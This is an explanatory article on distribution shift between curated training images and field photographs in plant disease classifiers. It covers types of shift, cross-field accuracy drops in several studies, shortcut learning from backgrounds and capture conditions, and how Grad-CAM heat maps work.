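# Distribution Shift Between Curated Training Images and Real-World Inputs, with Crop Inspection as the Main Case

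## What distribution shift is

Distribution shift is a difference in statistical make-up between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it receives in use. It is a common reason an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) does well in its developers' tests but badly for its users.

Developers might train a leaf disease classifier on single leaves that they picked, laid on grey paper and photographed from above, with a plant pathologist recording the disease on each one. These photographs form a curated dataset, a collection that people have selected or staged under controlled conditions. A farmer then installs the classifier on a phone and points it at a plant in a field. The leaf is still on its stem, other leaves overlap it, soil is visible behind it and half of it is in shade. The disease is the same one the pathologist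 labelled, but almost everything else in the picture has changed. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes how models that score highly on well-centred leaves against plain backgrounds often fail on the field images that farmers send to diagnostic services.

### Training sets, test sets and domains

Developers usually divide their labelled images at random into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they use to measure its accuracy. This guards against memorization, since a model that had only stored its training images would do badly on new ones. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, used this method on PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 photographs of single leaves. Many leaves appear in several photographs, so they kept all the photographs of each leaf in the same set wherever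 the records allowed. Their best model labelled 99.35% of the test images correctly. When they trained on only a fifth of the collection and tested on the rest, accuracy was still 98.21%.

Those numbers are good evidence against memorization, but they are not evidence of how well a model will perform on phone photos taken in a field. A random split divides a single collection, so the training and test images share the same background, lighting and photographic routine. The test therefore measures in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on more images from the same source. A photograph from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026) goes further and argues that in-distribution scores depend heavily on how people acquired the images and are a poor guide to how hard the diseases are to recognize.

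Accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly, has a weakness of its own. If 95 leaves in 100 are healthy, a model that labels every leaf healthy scores 95% and finds no disease. Macro-F1 is a stricter score. For each class it combines precision (of the images that received this label, the share that deserved it) with recall (of the images that deserved this label, the share that received it):

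F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. The model that labels everything healthy gets an F1 of 0.97 on healthy leaves and 0 on diseased ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.49. Real models show a smaller gap between accuracy and macro-F1. The best classifier in *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026) reached 93.3% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.849 on the collection it was trained on.

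A domain is a set of images gathered under similar conditions, such as one field, one camera or one laboratory. The source domain is where the training images come from, and the target domain is where people will use the model. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (Nogami, Kagiwada and Iyatomi, 2025) treats each field as a domain because its images resemble one another in plant variety, background, composition, equipment and even the way symptoms appear. It cites an analysis by Shibuya and colleagues of more than 220,000 crop photographs, all from real fields. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.982 to 0.995 when training and test images came from the same field, and from 0.496 to 0.876 when they came from different fields. Training on field photographs therefore does not by itself prevent distribution shift, because one field can also be a narrow source.

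*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, defines distribution shift formally. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d, and the training data are a weighted mixture of domains. The mixture in deployment may include domains that had no weight in training, such as a farm that supplied no images. Or the domains may stay the same while their proportions change, which *WILDS* calls subpopulation shift. For example, a farm that supplied 5% of the training photographs might send half of the queries.

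### What ordinary training does

Ordinary training, known in the technical literature as empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a model to make its average error on the training images as small as possible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write the quantity to minimize as

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for the i-th of n images, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch. What developers actually want is a low expected error on future images. The average over past images is a reasonable substitute as long as both come from the same distribution.

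That sum includes no photographs of leaves against soil. If two models agree on every grey-paper photograph but disagree on every field photograph, they have the same training error and the same error on a random test split, so a developer cannot tell from either number which model works in the field.

Most developers start with a model already trained on a large, broad collection, a step called pretraining. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on images for the task at hand. Mohanty and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, replaced the last layer with one for their 38 crop-and-disease classes, and continued training. Compared with training from scratch, this raised the mean F1 of their stronger network from 0.984 to 0.993 when they trained on four fifths of the leaf images, and from 0.943 to 0.982 when they trained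 on one fifth. Pretraining helped more when task images were scarce, though these are all in-distribution scores.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each combination of the two in the training data, and q(x, y) gives the same for the data in use. Distribution shift means that p and q differ. To describe how they differ, it helps to split the joint distribution into factors, and there are two equivalent ways to do it:

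p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The first product multiplies how common an image is by how probable each label is, given that image. The second multiplies how common a class is by how probable each image is, given that class. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), the second product is convenient when the label causes the input, as a disease causes spots on a leaf. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard types of shift by which factor changes.

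**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a tomato leaf with late blight may be photographed on grey paper for the training set and in front of wet soil in the field. A pathologist would give both pictures the same label, but a model can fail on the field picture because it has learned the link between image and label only for the kinds of image it was trained on. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that the training and target distributions may not overlap, in which case adaptation is impossible without further assumptions. Importance weighting, a classical correction, gives more weight to the training images most typical of the target, so it cannot help if no training image resembles the target.

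**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, developers train a classifier on equal numbers of rusted and healthy wheat leaves, and growers use it in a dry year when rust is rare. Rusted leaves look the same as they did in training but make up a smaller share of the inputs.

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x), so that the same picture now has a different correct label. One advisory service might call a leaf diseased at the first lesion, while another waits until lesions cover a tenth of its surface. A model that learned from the first service's labels will call every lightly spotted leaf diseased, which the second service would count as an error. Hughes, Kopetzky and McRoberts (2020), in *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors*, describe a crop protection standard under which a crop counts as a case if its end-of-season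 assessment indicates economically significant damage. A change in the crop's price could shift that threshold without any change in the plants.

Under the strict definition of concept shift in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), the distribution of images stays exactly the same, so unlabelled photographs can't reveal the shift, however many there are. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change in class definitions "annotation shift" and warns that fixing it may require people to relabel some of the images.

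Papers use these names differently. Yang and colleagues treat "conditional shift" as another name for concept shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses it for a change in p(x | y), where a disease looks different in another population or through another device. *Causality matters in medical imaging* separates population changes from device changes, and the same distinction applies to crops. A new phone changes how the camera records a lesion, while a new plant variety may change the lesion itself. Either change fits the definition of covariate shift as long as each image still has the same correct label.

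### Label shift in numbers

Label shift is the easiest type to overlook, because every image looks normal. For example, a detector might have 95% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 95% of diseased leaves) and 95% specificity (it stays silent for 95% of healthy ones). Its developers tested it on a set where half the leaves were diseased, but a grower uses it in a field where 2% are diseased. For 1,000 leaves from each, the results are as follows.

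| | Half diseased | 2% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased leaves | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 475 | 19 |
| False alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 28% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The fourth row follows from Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

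Prevalence is the fraction of leaves with the disease. At 2% prevalence, the numerator is 0.019 and the denominator is 0.068. There are now so many healthy leaves that a 5% error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are correct alarms for diseased leaves.

The detector itself has not deteriorated. Lipton and colleagues prove that a fixed model's error rates within each class stay the same if the distribution of images within each class does, because the model's output depends on the true class only through the image. But Hughes and colleagues observe that sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true state of the crop, which nobody knows at the moment of decision. The grower knows only that the alarm has gone off and needs to know how likely it is to be correct, which also depends on prevalence.

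In this example, accuracy stays the same when the class proportions change, but macro-F1 changes because precision does. A fall in macro-F1 between two collections can therefore come partly from different class proportions, even if the model is just as able to tell the classes apart.

The shift also changes the right answer for ambiguous pictures. Suppose a faint spot had a 90% chance of being disease in the balanced test set, or odds of 9 to 1. Before anyone looks at the leaf, the odds of disease are 1 to 1 in the test set but 1 to 49 in the field, so the odds for the same spot fall in proportion to 9 to 49, or a chance of about 16%. Label shift therefore generally changes p(y | x) as well, which covariate shift by definition does not. The label shift and covariate shift assumptions can both hold when the image leaves no doubt about the label, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, but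 early symptoms often do leave doubt.

### Classes absent from training

Sometimes the correct label is not among the model's classes. The final layer of one of Mohanty and colleagues' networks outputs 38 numbers, one for each class, that add up to 1. If the network is given a photograph of wheat, a crop missing from its training set, it will still divide all of its confidence among the classes for apples, tomatoes and the other crops it was trained on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a medical example in which a skin classifier is shown a rare disease outside its classes and returns "normal skin". Reweighting the known classes, as in Lipton and colleagues' method for label shift, does not help here, because the method assumes that every class in the target data also occurs in the training data.

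Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into the known classes or an additional "unknown" class. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) applies it to an electronic nose that checks oak seedlings for root disease. The paper describes a common method, in which the system computes a novelty score for each sample and returns "unknown" if the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it returns the most probable known class.

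Moving from leaves photographed on grey paper to a working farm can involve several of these changes at once: new backgrounds, different disease rates, and a few diseases missing from the training images. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a test to distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the images themselves. The test estimates the prevalence in the new images, resamples the old ones to match, and compares the two sets again. If a difference remains, the images themselves must have changed.

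### What a remedy needs from the target domain

Remedies for distribution shift differ mainly in what data they require from the target domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz classify training methods by the same criterion. Domain generalization requires no target data. It trains on labelled images from several source domains in the hope that what holds across all of them will hold in a new one. Using a large pretrained model unchanged requires no target data either. Unsupervised domain adaptation needs unlabelled target images during training, while test-time adaptation uses only the unlabelled images that arrive once the model is in use. Fine-tuning on local photographs requires someone who can identify the disease to label them.

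A small set of labelled images may be easier to collect than a large set of unlabelled ones, even though each unlabelled image takes less work to obtain. Nogami and colleagues argue that unsupervised adaptation typically needs a large volume of target images, which may not exist, and that a small labelled set is a realistic alternative. Their method uses ten labelled images per disease.

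## How far accuracy falls when crop models leave their training images

Mohanty and colleagues published their 99.35% score and a far lower one in the same 2016 paper. Later studies have also found large drops in accuracy, including when models trained on one set of field photographs were tested on another.

### PlantVillage and the 2016 experiment

The PlantVillage photographs cover 14 crop species and 26 diseases. Each of the 38 classes specifies a crop and its condition, such as potato with late blight or healthy potato, so a model has to identify both correctly. Each photograph shows a leaf facing up on a uniform background. Mohanty and colleagues shrank the photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and ran 60 versions of the experiment, varying the network, whether it was pretrained, the share of images held out for testing, and whether the images were in colour, in greyscale or with the background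 cut away. Even the worst version labelled 85.53% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 2.63% for random guessing.

They then tested the models on photographs from other sources, such as agricultural extension services, which advise farmers. They found these through Bing's image search and IPM Images, an online picture library. After checking the images by eye, they had one set of 121 and another of 119. The best model got 31.40% of the first set right and 31.69% of the second.

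These sets are small. A score of 31.40% on 121 images means 38 correct answers, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 24% to 40%. The scores may also be slightly high. A model trained on cut-out leaves did best on the first set and one trained on ordinary colour images did best on the second, which suggests that each score is the highest of several. Pictures that an advisory service publishes also probably show the disease more clearly than a farmer's own snapshots would.

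The model's second and later guesses were of some use. The correct class was among its five most probable in 52.89% of cases in the first set and 65.61% in the second. Five random picks would include it 13% of the time. An app that listed the model's top five guesses would still have left out the right answer for nearly half of the first set.

Growers normally know which crop they planted, so Mohanty and colleagues also scored the model with the crop given. They left out crops with only one class, because the crop alone would identify the class. Accuracy rose to 47.8% on the first set and 54.5% on the second. For crops with at least three classes, accuracy was 41.1% and 48.5%.

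Guessing also becomes easier when the crop is known. In those four tests, guessing would score 22.5%, 31.4%, 17.9% and 28.8%. One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the gap between guessing and a perfect score a model closes. The original model closed about 30% of that gap when it had to name the crop as well, and between 28% and 34% when the crop was given. Supplying the crop made the question easier, but there is little sign that the model became better at telling diseases apart.

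Much larger collections of photographs from farms have not eliminated the drop in accuracy, although Mohanty and colleagues expected that more data, and more variable data, would be enough to raise accuracy substantially. PlantVillage also had problems of its own. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) reports 49.0% accuracy for a model given only eight background pixels per image.

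### From one field to another

The Japanese analysis of more than 220,000 crop photographs used about four times as many images as PlantVillage contains. *Evaluation and Investigation of an Automatic Plant Disease Diagnosis System* (Shibuya, 2022) reports the results by crop. The labels are unusually reliable because experts deliberately infected the plants, either directly or through insects, and grew them in isolation to prevent a second disease. The photographs include both early and typical symptoms.

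For each crop, Shibuya trained a network on images from one group of fields, then tested it on new images from those fields and on images from other fields.

| Crop | Classes | Training images | Test images, other fields | Macro-F1, same fields | Macro-F1, other fields | Accuracy, other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | 10 | 82,845 | 34,133 | 0.982 | 0.453 | 61.7% |
| Tomato | 10 | 38,648 | 13,956 | 0.990 | 0.652 | 84.1% |
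| Eggplant | 7 | 30,645 | 3,042 | 0.989 | 0.763 | 81.6% |
| Strawberry | 4 | 16,859 | 2,307 | 0.995 | 0.876 | 88.3% |

Other accounts of this work give slightly different figures for the worst crop, but the differences are too small to affect the conclusion. Nogami and colleagues, citing a workshop paper on the same analysis, put the lowest macro-F1 at 0.496. Kudo, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2024), in *Few-shot Metric Domain Adaptation*, report accuracy of 64% to 88% on other fields.

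Cucumber had the most training images and the lowest score on other fields, while strawberry had the fewest images and the highest score. A large number of training images does not prevent low accuracy on other fields when the images come from few places. All 24,209 cucumber training images of mosaic disease come from a single field. The comparison does not show that extra images do harm, because strawberry is an easier problem, with four classes to cucumber's ten.

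For tomato, the result depends heavily on the choice of metric. The same predictions scored 84.1% on accuracy but only 0.652 on macro-F1. Macro-F1 gives each disease equal weight, although the test set from other fields had 4,250 tomato images of powdery mildew and only 33 of bacterial canker.

Shibuya also tested two suspected causes of the loss. Removing the background raised macro-F1 on other fields by about 0.03 for cucumber and 0.01 for tomato, but lowered it by almost 0.03 for strawberry and barely changed it for eggplant. Many of the project's collaborators had reported that the distance between camera and leaf reduced accuracy, so Shibuya also tried cropping each picture to the leaf nearest its centre. This raised the score by 0.01 for strawberry and 0.03 for cucumber, the two crops tested. Shibuya concluded that the loss comes from many small differences between fields rather than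 a single main cause.

Nogami and colleagues trained a newer network on a similar Japanese collection, and it did no better on unseen fields. Its average F1 was 0.477 for cucumber, 0.615 for tomato and 0.755 for eggplant. Scores varied greatly between diseases. The F1 for powdery mildew on tomato was 0.954, which would be good enough for many uses, but for bacterial spot on cucumber it was 0.017, even though the training set included 4,362 images of it.

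Kudo and colleagues blame random splitting for the very high scores in much of the earlier literature. They call such splitting a form of data leakage, meaning that training gives the model information about the test images.

### Between three collections of rice photographs

Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, ran a similar test on 5,419 images from three public datasets. RiceLeafBD has about 1,500 photographs taken indoors against a white background, and Dhan-Shomadhan has about 2,000 taken in fields. The third, from the Bangladesh Rice Research Institute (BRRI), is a more mixed set of about 1,900 field images that also includes pest damage.

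The three collections give six ways to train on one and test on another. They don't all cover the same diseases, so Paul kept only the classes that each pair shared. RiceLeafBD and Dhan-Shomadhan shared brown spot and tungro, a viral disease. RiceLeafBD and BRRI shared tungro and healthy leaves. Dhan-Shomadhan and BRRI, the two field collections, shared blast, scald and tungro. Paul trained three pretrained networks in each direction with three random seeds each, for a total of 54 models.

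Models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.719 on images from the collection they were trained on and 0.436 on images from other collections, a fall of 39%. The direction of transfer made a large difference between BRRI, which has varied field images, and RiceLeafBD, which has tidy studio ones. Models trained on BRRI scored 0.60 on RiceLeafBD, but models trained on RiceLeafBD scored only 0.37 on BRRI.

The average macro-F1 of 0.436 is roughly what random guessing would achieve, because the tests across collections had only two or three classes. If the classes were equally common, guessing would score 0.5 with two classes and 0.33 with three, or about 0.44 averaged over the six directions. The 0.37 for studio-trained models on BRRI images is close to the 0.33 that a model would get by giving every image the same label.

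The 0.719 also needs to be read with care because it averages 0.901 on RiceLeafBD with 0.618 on Dhan-Shomadhan and 0.638 on BRRI. The models trained on field images were therefore already weak on their own datasets. Paul acknowledges that weak source models may explain part of the gap.

Paul then tried several remedies:

- **Augmentation**, which means randomly altering the training images, here with flips, rotations and colour changes. The average rose from 0.436 to 0.506, with gains in 15 of 18 combinations of network and direction. This was the most consistent improvement, though the paper lists the same alterations in its ordinary training recipe, so it is unclear exactly what changed between the two conditions.
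- **Blacking out everything except the leaf.** One segmentation method raised the average by 0.066, just short of conventional statistical significance, and a cruder one raised it by 0.040. Some directions gained much more than others.
- **A different kind of network.** Paul took DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained without labels, left it unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its output. It scored 0.721 within collections and 0.451 across them, almost the same as the other networks.
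- **Adaptive batch normalization (AdaBN)**, which recalculates a network's internal averages on the unlabelled target images. It lowered the score of the largest network by 0.119 and of the middle one by 0.060, and raised that of the smallest by 0.013. The harm tended to be greater where the two collections had more different class proportions.
- **Training on two collections and testing on the third.** This did not recover the lost performance either.

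Even the best of these averages is not far above guessing. With only three collections, an unusual one can affect four of the six train-test pairs, so the ranking of the remedies is less certain than the size of the accuracy drop.

### A camera in the vineyard, the orchard and the carrot field

All the tests so far used photographs that people had composed. OPTIMA, an EU-funded project to reduce pesticide use, put a camera on a trolley that a tractor could pull, to detect diseased patches that sprayers could later target. *A Smart Camera With Integrated Deep Learning Processing for Disease Detection* (Polder, Blok and colleagues, 2025) describes the camera's 2021 trials in an Italian vineyard, a Spanish apple orchard and a French carrot field. The camera took about 255,000 pictures, and crop experts selected small, varied subsets for the evaluation.

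The system was an object detector, which draws a box around each diseased leaf instead of giving the whole picture one label. Polder and colleagues trained a first version on images from earlier years, taken with other cameras, including phones, and under different growing conditions. They then trained it further on images from the 2021 trials and tested both versions on the same images. They call the first version's test "open-set", but the diseases were the same as in training and only the images were unfamiliar.

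| | Diseased leaves in test | Found: earlier images only | Found: after field training | False alarms: earlier images only | False alarms: after field training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape, downy mildew | 105 | 47 | 61 | 118 | 18 |
| Apple, scab | 134 | 6 | 60 | 78 | 72 |
| Carrot, Alternaria leaf blight | 178 | 9 | 67 | 238 | 73 |

Training on field images raised F1 from 0.348 to 0.663 for grape, from 0.055 to 0.451 for apple and from 0.042 to 0.421 for carrot. The models trained without field images failed in different ways. The grape model found almost as many diseased leaves as its field-trained counterpart but raised more than six times as many false alarms, which would have meant spraying healthy vines. The apple model missed 128 of 134 scabbed leaves.

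Polder and colleagues attribute part of the apple result to the copper sulfate that the grower had sprayed on the trees to stop the scab from spreading. The grower had not done this in the earlier years, and the coating made the leaves reflect sunlight. Overlapping leaves, changing light and motion blur also made the task harder. On carrots, the first version could not pick out the very small lesions.

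The second version had two advantages that a newly installed system would lack. It started from the first version's weights, so it had learned from both sets of images, and its extra training images came from the same trials as the test images. It still missed more than half of the diseased apple and carrot leaves. The first version, which had not trained on similar images, failed almost completely on the field images.

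An earlier study of cucumber farms, *A comparable study* (2019), found an equally steep fall. It used standard object detectors to find disease in wide-angle pictures from fixed cameras, with many leaves in each frame. Their F1 was 0.815 to 0.841 on images from the same population as the training data, but 0.044 to 0.062 on a completely different test set. A system that first located each leaf and then diagnosed it separately scored 0.334 to 0.389 on the different set, which recovered a good part of the loss but would still have left most diagnoses unreliable.

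### Why the falls cannot be averaged

The table below puts the four main comparisons side by side.

| Study | Metric | Training and test images similar | Training and test images different | Size of the test on different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | Accuracy, 38 classes | 99.35% | 31.40% and 31.69% | 121 and 119 images |
| Shibuya | Macro-F1, 4 to 10 classes | 0.982 to 0.995 | 0.453 to 0.876 | 53,438 images |
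| Paul | Macro-F1, 2 or 3 classes across collections | 0.719 | 0.436 | Test portions of 5,419 images |
| Polder and colleagues | F1 for detecting diseased leaves | 0.421 to 0.663 | 0.042 to 0.348 | 417 diseased leaves |

An average of these falls would mean very little, because the metrics measure different things, as the tomato results show, and guessing produces a different score in each case. An accuracy of 31% is about twelve times what guessing achieves with 38 classes, whereas a macro-F1 of 0.436 with two or three classes may be no better than guessing.

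Which model's score fell further depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the higher score. Mohanty and colleagues' PlantVillage model lost 68 percentage points, while the carrot detector's F1 differed by only 38 points between the two versions. As a proportion of the higher score, the carrot detector lost 90% and the PlantVillage model lost 68%.

The studies also differ in whether they keep the test images the same. In the first three, the test images change along with the conditions, so a lower score may partly reflect images that are harder for any model. *Evaluating Impacts between Laboratory and Field-Collected Datasets for Plant Disease Classification* (Fenu and Malloci, 2022) compared laboratory and field collections of the same crops and diseases. One network scored 99.57% on laboratory photographs of apple leaves and 82.57% on field photographs.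 For coffee leaves, it scored 99.31% and 82.90%. Polder and colleagues avoided differences in image difficulty by using the same test images and changing only the training.

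## What models learn from curated images besides the disease

A leaf photograph contains traces of the light, the camera and the surface behind the leaf. If any of these differs between diseases, a classifier can use it to predict the label. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as working on in-distribution test images but failing on out-of-distribution ones.

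### How a shortcut forms

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a penalty for errors. That penalty depends only on the predicted and correct labels, so it is the same whether the network relied on a lesion or on something else in the picture.

Suppose a team photographs its blighted potato leaves on an overcast afternoon and its healthy ones on a sunny morning, so that the blighted leaves share a bluish tint. The network can then lower its training loss by responding to the tint, just as it can by responding to lesions. The test photographs come from the same two sessions, so test accuracy is also high. The problem appears only when someone photographs a blighted leaf in sunshine.

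Geirhos and colleagues produced this effect on purpose by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once position no longer indicated the shape. At least three features separated stars from moons in both the training pictures and similar test pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network's design matters too. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the position rule.

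When several cues predict the label, a model does not always rely on the most predictive one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it. In artificial datasets with two cues, networks with just one hidden layer relied too much on the easier cue even though it was less predictive, while linear models showed little of this bias. A tint covers the whole picture, while an early lesion may cover very little of it, so the tint could well be easier to learn.

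### The eight-pixel experiment

Noyan distinguishes two kinds of dataset bias that can reveal an image's label. Background bias links an object to its usual surroundings, such as cows to grass. Capture bias links a label to traces in the image of the camera, the light or the habits of the person collecting the data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case of capture bias. A pneumonia classifier learned to recognize hospitals, for example from a metal token on the X-ray, and predicted pneumonia fairly well from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

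The PlantVillage team picked the leaves, placed them against a grey or black background and photographed them outdoors with a single camera, on sunny and cloudy days. Noyan expected little background bias because a grey background has no natural connection with any disease. Capture bias was more likely, and Mohanty and colleagues had already found very strong colour casts in some parts of the collection.

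To measure the bias, Noyan kept only eight pixels from each image, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. These make up less than 0.1% of the background. He trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on four fifths of the images. It classified the crop and disease correctly in 49.0% of the remaining images, compared with 2.6% for random guessing among the 38 classes. Noyan ran the same test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose plain backgrounds should reveal nothing about the digit, and got 11.7%, where guessing would score 10%.

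Some details of the design inflate the 49.0% accuracy. PlantVillage's classes differ greatly in size, and the largest, orange leaves with citrus greening, has about 5,500 images. A model that gave every picture that label would score about 10%. Noyan also split the images at random without keeping photographs of the same leaf together, so the forest may have matched some test images to near-identical shots in the training set. If a leaf reached the edge of the frame, the sampled pixels would include its colour. However, Noyan points out that eight pixels understate the bias, because capture conditions also affect the rest of the picture, including the leaf.

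For the same reason, segmentation (cutting the leaf out of its background) does not remove capture bias. A leaf cut out of a yellowish photograph is still yellowish. Noyan tested this with blur, giving a random forest only a single number for how blurred each image was. It scored 11.7% on whole images, 10.0% on cut-out leaves and 10.8% on backgrounds alone. Removing the background made little difference, as he argued. But all three scores are close to the 10% a model would get by always answering citrus greening, so this is much weaker evidence than the eight-pixel experiment.

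Adding photographs to a dataset can create a new shortcut. Noyan's example is an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 classes, of which 18 had only field photographs and 28 had only laboratory ones. A model trained on it can rule out many classes by recognizing whether a photograph was taken in a field or a laboratory. He recommends that collectors identify nuisance factors like the setting in advance and either hold them constant or randomize them across classes.

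### Evidence that models also use the leaf

Noyan's random forest could learn from almost nothing but the background. A network trained on whole photographs can also learn from the lesions, so the eight-pixel result shows that the background contains a usable cue, but not that such networks rely on it.

In 2016, Mohanty and colleagues trained networks on colour, greyscale and cut-out versions of the PlantVillage images. Their best network's mean F1 was 0.993 on both colour photographs and cut-out leaves, and 0.980 on greyscale photographs, so a network can score very highly without the background. The script that cut out the leaves also corrected colour casts, so tint cannot explain much of the cut-out score either, but differences in focus or in how people chose the leaves could still contribute.

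Each version had its own network, so although the network trained on cut-out leaves had to use the leaf, the one trained on whole photographs might still have used the background. A learned dependence on PlantVillage's backgrounds cannot fully explain the fall in accuracy on outside photographs in the 2016 results, because the network that scored 31.40% on the first outside set had trained on cut-out leaves.

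Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, tested a single network on three versions of the same 3,109 PlantVillage images, covering 15 classes of tomato, potato and pepper leaves. Accuracy was 98.97% on the original images, 96.62% with the background blacked out and 23.58% with the leaf blacked out. Guessing uniformly at random would score 6.7%, and always naming the largest class would score about 16%. With the leaf blacked out, the macro-F1 was 0.259, far above the roughly 0.02 from always giving the same answer, so those images contained some information about the class.

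That information may not have come from the background. The program found leaves by their colour and blacked them out, which left a hole in the shape of each leaf. Molhi and colleagues attribute part of the 23.58% to these outlines. They also acknowledge that their colour thresholds can work poorly on badly discoloured leaves, so some diseased tissue could have stayed in the "background" picture.

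A larger limitation is that the network had already trained on equal shares of original images, cut-out leaves and leaves on random backgrounds. The test shows that a network trained to ignore backgrounds can mostly do so, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training. Molhi and colleagues also calculate that the drop from 98.97% to 23.58% is 76.2% of the original accuracy, and they attribute that share of the network's predictive ability to the leaf. Predictive ability can't be divided between leaf and background in this way, because the network reached 96.62% with the leaf alone.

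In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing ordinary training. They trained four kinds of network on whole images from eight plant datasets, then tested them on 20 × 20 pixel patches from the corners and centre of each test image. The table gives average accuracy for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Whole images | Patches | Guessing evenly |
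|---|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage, 15 classes | 87.5% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| PlantDoc, diseases in field photographs | 44.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Cassava, diseases in field photographs | 71.3% | 33.6% | 20.0% |
| DeepWeeds, weed species | 68.1% | 51.7% | 11.1% |
| OpenSprayer, weed detection | 93.4% | 70.2% | 50.0% |

The PlantVillage networks scored 12.9% from a patch of background, far less than Noyan's random forest scored from eight pixels. Always naming the largest class would score higher than that in Molhi and colleagues' 15-class version. Class sizes also explain other results. When Dalal and colleagues used the same number of test images for every DeepWeeds class, patch accuracy fell to about chance, but on OpenSprayer it stayed clearly above chance.

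A low patch score does not prove that a network ignores the background. A 20-pixel patch enlarged to fill a 224-pixel input looks unlike anything in the training set, so a cue that influences predictions on a whole photograph may have no effect in the enlarged patch.

### Heat maps and errors on field photographs

In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) investigated why accuracy falls on field photographs. Their network, also called TinyCNN, has 193,190 adjustable weights and is small enough to run on a phone. It scored 98.88% on PlantVillage but only 13.10% on 252 photographs from PlantDoc. Two larger pretrained networks fell from above 99.6% to 28.57% and 26.98%. The researchers then made heat maps of some representative PlantDoc photographs, and in every case they displayed, more than 80% of the heat lay outside the leaf. They concluded that the networks had partly learned to recognize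 how the PlantVillage images were taken, and that this explains the fall.

They made the maps with a method that *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where in the picture the network detected each of many patterns. Grad-CAM first works out how much the score for a class would change if each value in a feature map rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the grid to get one weight per feature map:

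α_f = (1/N) Σ ∂s / ∂A_f(i, j)

Here s is the score for the class, A_f(i, j) is the value of feature map f at position (i, j), and N is the number of positions. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_f A_f(i, j))

The last step stretches the resulting grid over the photograph.

The averaging can make Grad-CAM highlight regions the model didn't use. If the later layers use only the top half of a feature map, the average weight still applies to the bottom half, and any activity there shows up as heat. Draelos and Carin identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau demonstrated it in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), where Grad-CAM put heat in the bottom 24% of the image even though the network's output could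 not depend on that region.

This flaw does not affect TinyCNN, which ends by averaging each feature map over all positions and passing the results to a single linear layer. Draelos and Carin prove that for this design, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer correctly shows which grid positions raised the score.

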